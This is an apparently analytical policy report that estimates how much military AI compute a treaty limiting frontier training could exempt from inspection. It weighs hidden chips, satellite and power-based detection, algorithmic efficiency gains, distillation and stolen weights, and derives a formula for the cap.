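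Under Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centers would all join a registry and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten compares this to American rules for addictive medicines, which require tracking pills from the factory to the pharmacy. The registry would work best for chips made after it opens. The verification technology would also take one to two years to develop, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary of the proposal, so tracking would probably be weakest in the treaty's first years.

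Some missing chips will have broken, and others will belong to small firms in dozens of countries with poor records, so not all of them would be in a hidden cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* treats its figure of one million chips as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, and a violating government would probably control only a fraction of those chips. The 300,000 in the worked example is also an upper bound, so a negotiator who treated it as the expected size of a secret project would be too pessimistic.

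Declared chips leave a similar gap if inspectors cannot account for all of the chips' working hours. One percent of the hours of 20 million H100e equals 200,000 H100e running constantly, which could deliver about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Those hours would be scattered over hundreds of sites, so no single run could use them all. The risk is clearer at one large campus. If 5% of the hours at a site with 500,000 H100e went unexplained, they could deliver 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is too little to break a freeze, but it is 70 times the level at which the draft treaty bans training.

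### Signs that would reveal a diversion

A large computing site has to be built, supplied with power and chips, cooled and staffed, and each of these steps leaves evidence. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an easy case for outsiders to study, because Huawei announced it openly and nobody suspects it of breaking any treaty. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that it had 81,000 H100e in operation, less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis.

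The researchers began with commercial satellite images. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern zone has few cooling towers, so it probably doesn't hold AI chips, which produce far more heat than ordinary servers. In the other two zones, the researchers identified the type, size and number of cooling units on four buildings and calculated how much heat they could remove. From that, they estimated a capacity of 286 megawatts for the computers inside.

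The images could not show how many racks were full or which chips they held. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry estimates how full the racks were from a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding district. To estimate the mix of chips, Cottier and Bye used estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They calculated that the site held 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 of the older 910B. They checked this result against Huawei's sales and found that Horinger would have used 11% of all the 910Cs sold, which is plausible. The same comparison could expose a diversion. If the total for all known sites fell far short of sales, analysts would know how many chips to look for.

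Some images also showed signs that the buildings were running. Water vapor was visible above a cooling tower in one, and moving fans had left colored smears in others. A local government notice about a completed building helped date the next expansion.

Even so, the 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, a wide range for a site whose owner advertises it. The top of the range is 1.7 times the central estimate, so if a government declared 50,000 H100e at a closed site and installed 80,000, images like these probably couldn't prove the declaration false. Everyone also expects an excluded site to have guards, cooling and a large power supply, which makes it an obvious place to send diverted commercial chips.

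Construction gives more warning than operation does. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, the first AI building was running by June 2025, and the site reached 81,000 H100e in August 2026. Foreign governments would have had nearly three years to ask questions. But the original Colossus was built in just over four months, according to Epoch AI's national-project study, so a wealthy builder working quickly could give much less warning.

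The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poor for finding unknown sites or monitoring finished ones. The study concentrates on data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, which are the easiest to see from space. With chips as efficient as the Navy's, 50 megawatts supports about 55,000 H100e. Satellite images are therefore most useful for detecting violations of a frontier freeze, and they would almost never reveal the few hundred chips that could break a 10^24 ban.

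The study also describes how aerial photographs exposed a breach of a numerical limit. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but the photographs, taken in 2025, showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after local complaints. Treaty parties could check an excluded site in the same way, by counting its generators and cooling units from outside without learning about the work indoors.

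Power records could narrow the search for unknown sites. Scher and Thiergart put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and cite a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centers in the world exceeded 10 megawatts. Investigators could check that many sites one at a time, though the number has surely grown since. Power use is also becoming a less useful clue, because chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. If that continues, the same computing power would need only about 50 megawatts after two years. Chinese sites should be easier to find for now, because Horinger's computers draw about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e before cooling, compared with 0.75 for the Navy's rack.

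People may be the best source of information on smaller sites. CNAS proposed paying whistleblowers who report chip smuggling, as the US securities regulator does for financial fraud. The regulator's program has awarded more than $2.2 billion since 2011 and led to at least $7 billion in penalties. Rewards would probably work less well against a government's own secret program, where an informant risks prison or worse. Still, a large training run needs many engineers, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could use spies, leaks and official interviews to learn about smaller sites within a year.

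Even a large site might escape all these methods. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a site of 100,000 H100e difficult to conceal, but does not fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e.

### Whether hidden chips make the exclusion irrelevant

A skeptic could argue that negotiators are wasting effort on the military exclusion. If 300,000 H100e might be unaccounted for, an exclusion of 50,000 changes little. Adding the excluded chips would shorten a Grok 4-sized run from 55 days to 47. On this view, the parties should concede a generous exclusion in return for better tracking of commercial chips.

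The argument has some force under a very low ceiling. A few hundred H100e can break a 10^24 ban, and inspectors could not be sure of finding a cluster that small anywhere. A government could therefore commit a minimal breach even without a military exclusion. Refusing the exclusion would still limit how far it could exceed the ban, and a larger breach is the greater danger.

The argument is much weaker under a freeze, because the comparison is between chips a government certainly has and chips it might be able to hide. Excluded chips are legal, so finding them would not expose a violation. Only evidence of how they are being used would, and inspectors cannot enter the facilities to look for it.

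A hidden cluster could be discovered in any month it exists. Suppose, for illustration, that other governments have a 5% chance of finding it each month. The chance that it stays hidden through a year-long run is then 0.95^12, or about 54%. A cautious government might not accept those odds when discovery could bring sanctions or an attack, but it might well accept the smaller risk that someone working at an excluded site would reveal the run.

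How much an exclusion helps a violator also depends on its size. Hiding 5,000 H100e may be fairly easy, so excluding that many from inspection gives a violator little that it could not get anyway. Hiding 100,000 is hard, so an exclusion that large gives a government compute it could not otherwise rely on. The size at which other parties become confident of finding a hidden cluster is therefore a useful reference point for a cap, and that size should fall as tracking improves.

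If the parties believe, as the skeptic does, that a rival could hide a substantial number of chips, they also have a reason to allow fewer excluded ones. A violator would add its hidden chips to its excluded ones, and together they could be enough for a training run that neither stock could finish in time. With 100,000 of each, a Grok 4-sized run would take less than three months, instead of more than five with either stock alone.

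## Allowing for better algorithms and for models that already exist

The chip counts so far assume that a violator trains a new model from scratch with today's methods. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing, and a military can start from a model that someone else has already trained. Either advantage could plausibly cut the chips needed to match a model like Grok 4 from 180,000 H100e to around 20,000, although the evidence for both is weaker than a reader might assume from these numbers.

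### What algorithmic efficiency measures

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Researchers usually measure it by picking a test score and tracking how fast the smallest training run that reaches it shrinks over time. In an early example described in Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt 15 published image-recognition models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months.

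The share of the gain that new methods seem to explain depends heavily on the score chosen as the target. They seem to add little if the target is easy, because old methods could have reached it with a little more compute. For a hard target, old methods might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute, so new methods seem to explain nearly all of the gain.

Better training data counts as well as better algorithms, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" to cover both. It treats an improvement as a multiplier on compute, so a cap on the number of chips loosens each year even if nobody buys any. For a run that needs *F* FLOP today, with efficiency improving by a factor *r* each year, the requirement after *t* years is:

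**FLOP needed = F ÷ r^t**

### How fast the requirement falls

Treaty proposals most often put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. That figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which gathered more than 200 test results for language models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. The data end before developers began to rely on heavy post-training, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

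Newer estimates tend to be higher and much less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. To estimate how much extra compute adds by itself, they compared models within three of Meta's Llama families, each of which used the same methods at different sizes. They attributed the remaining improvement across the industry to better methods, and concluded that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year. But the estimate was about fourfold when based on Llama 2 and twentyfold when based on Llama 3.1, and the full range ran from no improvement to 50-fold.

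MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports still faster progress. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures "catch-up", meaning how quickly other developers match a score after somebody first reaches it. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The author expected 20-fold progress in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

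A commenter on the full post argued that the results for individual score levels, which ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, were too erratic to trust. He also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. The author reran the analysis without them and got 44-fold instead of 60-fold, with the median unchanged, and the commenter withdrew that objection. His own forecast for one mid-sized model still implied a fall of about 13-fold in a year. But he warned that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

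Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. At the low end, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates to get about 2.5-fold a year. He gave half the weight to an estimate of how efficiently finished models run, which was his main interest, and the rest to three estimates that concern training.

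The table applies these rates to a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of the run for Grok 4. The chip counts assume 90 days and 35% utilization, as before.

| Yearly improvement | Needed after one year | H100e | Needed after two years | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^26 | 180,000 | 5 × 10^26 | 180,000 |
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli) | 2 × 10^26 | 73,000 | 8 × 10^25 | 29,000 |
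| Threefold (older estimate) | 1.7 × 10^26 | 61,000 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 20,000 |
| Sixfold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 8.3 × 10^25 | 31,000 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 5,100 |
| Tenfold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 5 × 10^25 | 18,000 | 5 × 10^24 | 1,800 |
| 20-fold (MIRI's expectation) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 9,200 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 460 |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the low estimate of installed American military compute, 55,000 H100e, could train a model matching Grok 4 in about 100 days after one year of progress and in 33 days after two. If they become ten times as efficient each year, then after two years the low guess for the PLA, 10,000 H100e, could do so in less than three weeks.

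A run of 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP would not break a freeze set at 5 × 10^26, and companies could also do one in inspected data centers. The falling compute requirement matters because a FLOP limit only approximates what a model can do. Suppose governments froze training at 5 × 10^26 FLOP because they feared what a run ten times larger would produce. After two years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, a run of 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the limit, would produce the same result. A military with 145,000 excluded H100e could finish that run in about four months.

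The price of using a finished model falls faster. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of the decline ranging from tenfold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

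Only part of that decline should enter a breakout calculation. According to the research Tadepalli used, chips deliver about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, and better methods account for another factor of about three. Price competition adds to the decline, and so do trade-offs in which a developer uses ten to a hundred times more compute in training to get a model that needs about a tenth as much to run. A negotiator who put 13-fold a year into the formula for training would therefore be counting lower prices and extra training compute as better methods.

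### Whether better methods need more compute

A capped stock of military chips would gain much less from better methods if those methods help only developers who also keep adding compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions improved efficiency less than twofold each, and those tested improved it less than tenfold together. The exception was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older type called the LSTM. It was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM for an easy target and 29 times for a harder one, and its advantage kept growing with the size of the run.

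They then extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, the typical size of a notable training run in 2023. The total gain since 2012 was 3,360-fold. The Transformer and one other change that helps at large scale, a better balance between model size and data, accounted for a factor of about 1,300. Improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed only about 2.6-fold over 11 years. Tadepalli, working from an earlier version of the study, converts that remainder to about 1.1-fold a year. If algorithms improved only at that rate, training that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the start of a treaty that stopped training runs from growing would still take about 4 × 10^26 two years later, or 150,000 H100e for 90 days.

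Excluded military chips totaling 10,000 H100e can deliver 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, about 2,000 times the 2023 run size used in this study. A military with that much compute already gets most of the benefit of the Transformer. It might miss the next improvement of that kind if the gains appear only in runs much larger than its chips can handle.

The largest experiment used about 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI calls extrapolating to runs 100,000 times larger "heroic". Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or reasoning models. Epoch AI points out that models improved over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. A courier could carry such data into a closed site. In one study that Gundlach and colleagues cite, a carefully chosen set of web text made training about ten times as efficient, though most older collections were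 within a factor of three of each other.

Other evidence suggests the answer depends on whether a violator wants to match existing models or surpass them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models, whose training runs grew nearly 5,000-fold. Over the same period, methods known across the industry made compute 7.5 times as effective, a gain of roughly three- to fourfold a year. But the smallest training run a major developer needed to reach a fixed, modest score shrank 50-fold.

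A government that wanted a model as good as today's best could therefore expect the compute requirement to fall quickly, but one that wanted something better than any existing model would probably still need most of the compute. The fast catch-up rates also depend partly on distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one that already exists. A commenter on MIRI's analysis made this point about some of the cheapest models in its data. If a treaty froze the largest training runs, developers would have no new larger models to distill, and after a few years the requirement would probably fall more slowly than the rates measured in 2023–2025 suggest.

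### Whether progress would slow under a treaty

Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute, including legal limits, could substantially slow the search for better methods. Some methods look ordinary or even harmful in small tests and show their benefits only in large ones, so researchers without large computers may never notice them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme version of this idea. In its model, better methods raise capability only while developers have enough compute to exploit them. Once compute stops growing, capability stalls, even if AI systems produce much better methods. The paper also offers a less comforting explanation. Developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected ever more compute. Researchers who knew compute would stay fixed would look for improvements that work without more of it, and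 nobody knows how many they would find.

A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks gives a rough sense of how much progress might continue without more compute. The leading models gained about 0.55 points a year on its scale, and better methods alone would have given about 0.3, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. This estimate assumes that methods help equally at every level of compute, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

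Scher and colleagues' draft would also restrict the research itself. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, a follow-up to the draft, that a treaty would need such restrictions to last more than a few months, because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold to 60-fold a year. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which would also make secret recruitment easier to notice.

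Classified programs would be the hardest to check. Barnett expects that states which keep inspectors out of military data centers may also keep them out of secret research. A count of training runs would then miss part of the exclusion's effect, because military researchers could look for algorithmic improvements that the treaty keeps others from testing. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, no inspected laboratory could test whether a new method works at 10^25 FLOP, but a military with 10,000 excluded H100e could run that test in about a month.

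AI systems could also do some of that research, which would make a shortage of people less of a limit. Tadepalli asks whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips or researchers, which is roughly the position of a secret program under a cap. In his account, progress accelerates if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, and if AI takes over more kinds of research task quickly enough. He thinks the second condition is easier to meet. For the first, he divides efficiency growth, which he puts at 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms, by growth in research staff, which he puts at 0.86. The ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

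Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He does not treat 49% as the probability of such an acceleration, because the inputs are too uncertain. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and new training runs, which a capped military stock would lack. The result is best read as a warning that progress within a small stock might not stay at a steady threefold a year.

### What published research gives a closed site

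Even when they work in secret, military researchers can read every published paper and copy every public dataset. Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups still publish methods for training across distant clusters, which would help a government whose chips are spread among many bases. A treaty that restricted publication would slow the flow of new research and data, but it could not withdraw what is already public.

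Some methods are never published. Mertens and colleagues found that the developer accounted for 14–18% of the differences in performance among models. Microsoft's models, many of them small, used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for release date and developer, a model near the top of the distribution used compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom.

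A military that had only the public literature might therefore need several times as much compute as the best company, and the table would overstate what its early runs could achieve. A government could narrow the gap by getting the methods from a company under its jurisdiction.

### Models already on classified networks

A military may not need to train its own base model. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, describing them as cloud providers, leading AI laboratories and developers of open models. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the NSA was also using Anthropic's Mythos that spring.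 So some of the world's strongest models were running in places that a treaty would probably exempt from inspection, though the agencies had too few of the newest chips to use all of them.

If a military only has access to such a model, its staff can send questions and receive answers, but the company decides how the model behaves. If the military possesses the weights, it can change the model by training it further. A classified network has no connection to the public internet, so the weights of any model it hosts must be on machines inside it. But the company may still control those machines, and its contract may forbid changes. DefenseScoop describes the agreements as deals to deploy the companies' AI, which leaves open who controls the weights.

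A treaty cannot depend on that arrangement surviving a violation. A government willing to break an international agreement would probably also break a contract with a software supplier, and the files would already be in its buildings. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run, so even a very strict cap on chips would still let a government store and run one.

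Access alone is useful too, because a model's answers can serve as training data for another model, a method called distillation. Epoch AI describes an early example in which a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT kept 97% of the original's abilities and took about 3% of the compute to train. Applied to Grok 4, the same ratio would mean about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5,500 H100e for 90 days, though nobody has shown that it holds for models of that size. Epoch AI also notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached, but does not by itself take a developer beyond it.

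### Open and stolen weights

Anyone can obtain some capable models without a contract, because developers of open-weight models publish the files. The largest are about one terabyte, according to Barnett. That fits on a single hard drive and would take about a day to download over a 100-megabit connection.

Open models trail the best closed ones by a small margin. On Epoch AI's combined index of test scores, the best closed model at the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154, and the best open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, scored 145. Qwen's score was slightly below that of OpenAI's o3, then eight months old, and the margins of error overlapped. Developers have since released stronger open models, most of them Chinese, which still lag by some months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that even models small enough for a consumer graphics card were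 a year or less behind the leaders.

A treaty that banned new open releases would leave existing open models in circulation, so an excluded site could start from them on the first day. This is a large advantage under a low ceiling, because many of these models already exceed it. The advantage is smaller under a freeze, since a violator would want something better than the companies' current models and would first have to make up the open models' lag behind them.

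Theft could remove the lag. Ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on chips and in saved checkpoints, and each copy could be stolen. Barnett thinks a developer's own staff are better placed than outsiders to extract the weights from secure hardware. An intelligence agency that recruited one of them would need to move only a single file to get a model that took several hundred million chip-hours to train, and the company might never find out.

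The parties could not undo this afterward. Barnett calls verified deletion of a model's weights "an unsolved problem", because a government that had erased every copy would have no way to prove it. Negotiators would have to assume that each military keeps the best model it could obtain before signing, and calculate what its excluded chips could add.

### What further training costs

Further training takes less compute than starting again because the base model has already learned language, facts and programming from trillions of words. Post-training keeps those abilities and adjusts the weights using a much smaller amount of specialized material. Epoch AI cites 2023 work finding that individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as a fivefold to 30-fold increase in training compute would. It also cites an estimate that the first reasoning models' gains on difficult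 science and mathematics tests were equivalent to those from a tenfold increase in training compute, although the models used more compute to answer each question.

The best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning spread around the same time, but that does not prove they caused the faster growth.

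It is harder to establish how much compute post-training uses. The older figure of 1–10% of training compute is out of date, and leading companies do not publish the current share. Epoch AI has found too little public data to work out even a trend. One comparison suggests how much a company can reduce total training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

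Because there is no reliable fraction, the table uses three to estimate how many chips it would take to repeat Grok 4's post-training, starting from an equally good base model. The first two are the old range, and the third is an assumption meant to represent a modern run with very heavy post-training.

| Post-training share of a 5 × 10^26 run | FLOP | H100e for 90 days | Time on 10,000 H100e | Time on 55,000 H100e |
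|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 × 10^24 | 1,800 | 17 days | 3 days |
| 10% | 5 × 10^25 | 18,000 | 5 months | 1 month |
| 50% | 2.5 × 10^26 | 92,000 | 2.3 years | 5 months |

If the share is 10% or less, existing US military compute could rework a stolen or commandeered frontier model within about a month. If it is closer to half, the same job would take most of a year's spare capacity on a busy system. If a few companies disclosed this ratio, that would narrow the estimate more than further study of test scores.

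The draft treaty limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. This would probably stop inspected companies from repeating a thorough post-training of a model that size, but chips excluded from inspection could exceed the limit within days without being detected. The shortage of people and specialized exercises would then be a bigger obstacle than chips, and the resulting model might still be weak at anything its base model had never learned.

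A negotiator who multiplied all these savings together would overstate the total. MIRI's rates of 16-fold to 60-fold a year already include distillation and post-training, so applying them to a run that starts from an existing model would count the same gain twice. Efficiency gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues got a 7.9-fold gain when they combined their improvements, but multiplying the individual results had predicted 21.7-fold.

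## Setting the size of the cap

A military exclusion is small enough if a government could not finish a forbidden training run before other governments found out and acted, even using all the excluded compute and every chip it had managed to hide. By this test, if a treaty freezes training at the estimated size of Grok 4's run and other governments need six months to respond, the cap is about 91,000 H100e on the day of signing, which is within the range estimated for the present American stock. Under the strictest draft treaty, the cap is about 180 H100e, or a single rack.

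### From the condition to a formula

At 35% utilization, one H100e performs 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP in six months (about 15.8 million seconds). A government with *N* excluded chips and *X* hidden ones can do *N* + *X* times as much.

The treaty's limit gives the compute that a violation needs on the day of signing, *D*. Better methods then reduce that figure by a factor *a* each year, and a violator who starts from an existing model has to do only a fraction *f* of the work. The exclusion is safe as long as

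**(N + X) × P × W < (f × D) ÷ a^t**

Solving for *N* gives the largest exclusion that meets the condition:

**N = (f × D) ÷ (a^t × P × W) − X**

| Letter | Meaning | Value in the worked cases |
|---|---|---|
| N | Cap on excluded military compute, in H100e | The result |
| D | FLOP that the smallest forbidden run needs at signing | 10^24, 5 × 10^26 or 1.3 × 10^27 |
| f | Share of that run still to do, given existing models | 1, then 0.1 |
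| a | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 3 |
| t | Years since signing | 0, then 1 |
| P | FLOP per second that one H100e achieves in a real run | 3.5 × 10^14 |
| W | Response window, in seconds | 15.8 million (six months) |
| X | Diverted or hidden chips, in H100e | 0, then up to 300,000 |

This worked model is original to this report. A violator with exactly *N* excluded chips would finish on the last day of the response window, so a real cap should be somewhat lower than *N*.

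The six-month value for *W* is an assumption. In that time other governments would have to notice a run inside a closed building, persuade skeptical allies that the evidence is real, agree on a response and carry it out. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives the nearest published figure. In its example, an agreement stops being worth keeping once a country would have less than about 6.9 months to act on a secret advance, because the monitoring needed to deter one would cost more than the countries gain by cooperating. This figure measures the time available to react rather than the time needed, and its inputs are illustrative. Still, the example suggests that a treaty would also be in trouble if its members took much longer than six months to react, and the paper predicts that the available time will shrink as compute grows.

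The cap is inversely proportional to *W*. Every cap below would halve if governments needed a year of warning, as American officials wanted from the Iran nuclear deal, and double if they could act within three months.

Whether *a* belongs in the formula depends on what the parties want to prevent. If they cared only about literal breaches of the FLOP limit, they could set *a* to 1, so that it never lowers the cap. The worked cases set it to 3 because the limit is a proxy for what a model can do.

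The fraction *f* can also be more than 1. If experiments doubled the compute a violator needed, *f* would be 2 and the cap would be twice as high as when *f* is 1. Negotiators should be slow to accept experiments as a reason to raise the cap, because a government could often get a working recipe and skip most of them.

### The cap under three treaties

The table gives *N* in H100e for three possible limits, with no hidden chips.

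| Treaty forbids runs above | At signing | After a year of threefold gains | After that year, with a tenth of the run left to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (draft treaty's ban) | 180 | 60 | 6 |
| 5 × 10^26 (freeze at the estimate for Grok 4) | 91,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 1.3 × 10^27 (freeze at the informal estimate for 2026 models) | 240,000 | 79,000 | 7,900 |

The draft ban's cap of 180 H100e equals the compute in the Naval Postgraduate School's one rack. A second rack anywhere in the American armed forces would exceed the cap, even without counting the weapons laboratories or the classified clouds.

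Scher and colleagues applied similar reasoning when they limited unmonitored clusters to 16 H100e each, but their draft does not say how many clusters a country may keep. Twelve such clusters would total 192 H100e, already above the cap. The draft forbids networking the clusters, rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring, or using them for prohibited training, and governments would have to detect any violations.

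For the draft's separate limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, the formula gives 18 H100e at signing. That is almost the same as the draft's figure of 16, although Scher and colleagues did not derive theirs this way. A military that already has a good model could break the post-training limit more easily than the training limit, so 18 is probably the more relevant figure for this treaty.

The draft treaty does not allow even 18 chips to be closed to inspection. If the technical body decides that its methods cannot verify well enough how some chips are being used, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that they stay off. A site that admits no inspectors could hardly meet that requirement. A government that wanted both this treaty and a military exclusion would have to rewrite the clause, and by this arithmetic it could ask to exempt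 almost no chips.

A freeze at Grok 4's size is a harder case, because the cap of 91,000 H100e is near the middle of the estimated range of 55,000 to 145,000 for American military compute. The United States might be over the cap on the day of signing, and no outsider could tell. After one year of threefold gains, the cap would fall to 30,000 H100e, less than the roughly 43,000 in El Capitan alone. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold gains, it would fall to 9,100.

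These declines are smooth only because the formula uses an average rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold, roughly two years' progress at the usual pace. They worry most about such jumps because governments might get little warning. An equally large advance would lower the cap from 91,000 to about 13,000 as soon as a military learned of it.

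The right-hand column is for a violator who already has a strong base model and only needs to post-train it. It assumes this takes a tenth of the original compute, the top of the old range for post-training's share. If modern post-training takes half of a run's compute, the cap after a year would be 15,000 H100e instead of 3,000. The threefold rate suits a low *f* better than the faster rates measured since 2023, because those already include some of the benefit of starting from other models.

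A freeze at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would leave room for all the military compute the United States is thought to have at signing. But this limit is also the least certain. If the largest run of 2026 turned out to be half that size, the cap would fall to about 120,000.

Some of the model's simplifications make the caps too strict. Military chips are scattered and busy, and if a defense ministry could spare only a fifth of them, it could hold five times as many as the cap allows and still be unable to finish in time. Negotiators should be wary of this argument, though, because a government set on breaking out could postpone its other work. Other simplifications make the caps too loose. A skilled team using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization would get about 10^15 FLOP per second from each H100e, and the three caps at signing would fall to 63, 32,000 and 82,000. Since the cap is meant to restrain a government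 that is trying hard to break out, a third of the table's figures seems a sensible place to start bargaining.

### What a negative cap means

Setting *X* to zero assumes that inspectors have found every commercial chip. The next table shows the caps at signing after subtracting different numbers of hidden chips.

| Treaty forbids runs above | None hidden | 30,000 hidden | 100,000 hidden | 300,000 hidden |
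|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 180 | −30,000 | −100,000 | −300,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 91,000 | 61,000 | −9,400 | −210,000 |
| 1.3 × 10^27 | 240,000 | 210,000 | 140,000 | −64,000 |

Tracking 98.5% of the 2025 world stock would leave 300,000 chips hidden, and all three caps would be negative. The hidden chips alone could then finish the forbidden run within the response window, so the treaty would fail its own test even if inspectors had access to every military site. With a cap of −64,000, inspectors would have to find 64,000 hidden chips to bring the cap to zero, and more than that before the treaty could exclude any military compute.

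Even if the parties refused the exclusion, they would have to improve tracking or respond faster. With a world stock of 60 million H100e, raising the cap from below zero to zero would require tracking about 99.85% of chips for a freeze at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 99.6% for one at 1.3 × 10^27. If tracking did not improve, governments would have to detect and stop a run on 300,000 chips in under 55 days to enforce the lower limit and under 143 days to enforce the higher one. They would have less than three hours to enforce the 10^24 ban.

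The 300,000 figure is an upper bound. Plan A estimates that a competent Chinese effort, started a year before a deal, could probably acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Out of 60 million H100e, that is 60,000 to 840,000. The bottom of the range would leave caps of about 31,000 under the smaller freeze and 180,000 under the larger, while the top would make both negative. Nobody has tried such a diversion under a real treaty, so the range is an informed guess.

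The United States could probably hide more chips than China could. Roughly 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and 10% to China, so if inspectors missed the same percentage in each country, they would miss about seven times as much compute in the United States. A treaty would most likely give both countries the same cap, which would then have to suit the country that could hide more. Each country could instead have its own cap, based on how well inspectors had tracked its commercial chips. That would reward openness, but the United States would get the smaller allowance despite having the larger military budget, and would probably refuse.

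### What armed forces want the chips for

Militaries want AI chips mainly to run finished models, and running a model at scale takes the same chips as training one. The Grace Blackwell chips that spy agencies were short of in 2026 were for running models. The *New York Times* report on the shortage, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes AI as particularly valuable for finding communications intercepts that analysts had overlooked, and says language models are now part of Maven, a system that helps military staff choose targets. A government asking for more excluded chips can therefore cite a real use for them, whether or not it also plans a forbidden training run.

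Military demand for compute will probably grow. According to Lackey, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed every part of the American national security establishment to speed up its use of AI. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported early department-wide deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. If that tuning changes a model's weights, it would fall under the draft treaty's limit on post-training. Such tuning is legitimate military work, but an observer outside the building could not distinguish it from the first weeks of a violation.

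By a rough calculation, ordinary use of AI by the American defense department could require about 210,000 H100e. The department has about three million military and civilian staff. Suppose each of them used a million tokens a day, which is plausible for someone working with an AI agent. Suppose also that the model uses 300 billion connections for each token, at two operations per connection, and that an H100e runs at 10% of its rated speed when answering questions. All of these inputs are assumptions, and a smaller model could cut the total several-fold. But the result is more than twice the cap for a freeze at Grok 4's size, even without any training. If the same chips were used for training instead, at 35% utilization for six months, they would deliver more than 10^27 FLOP.

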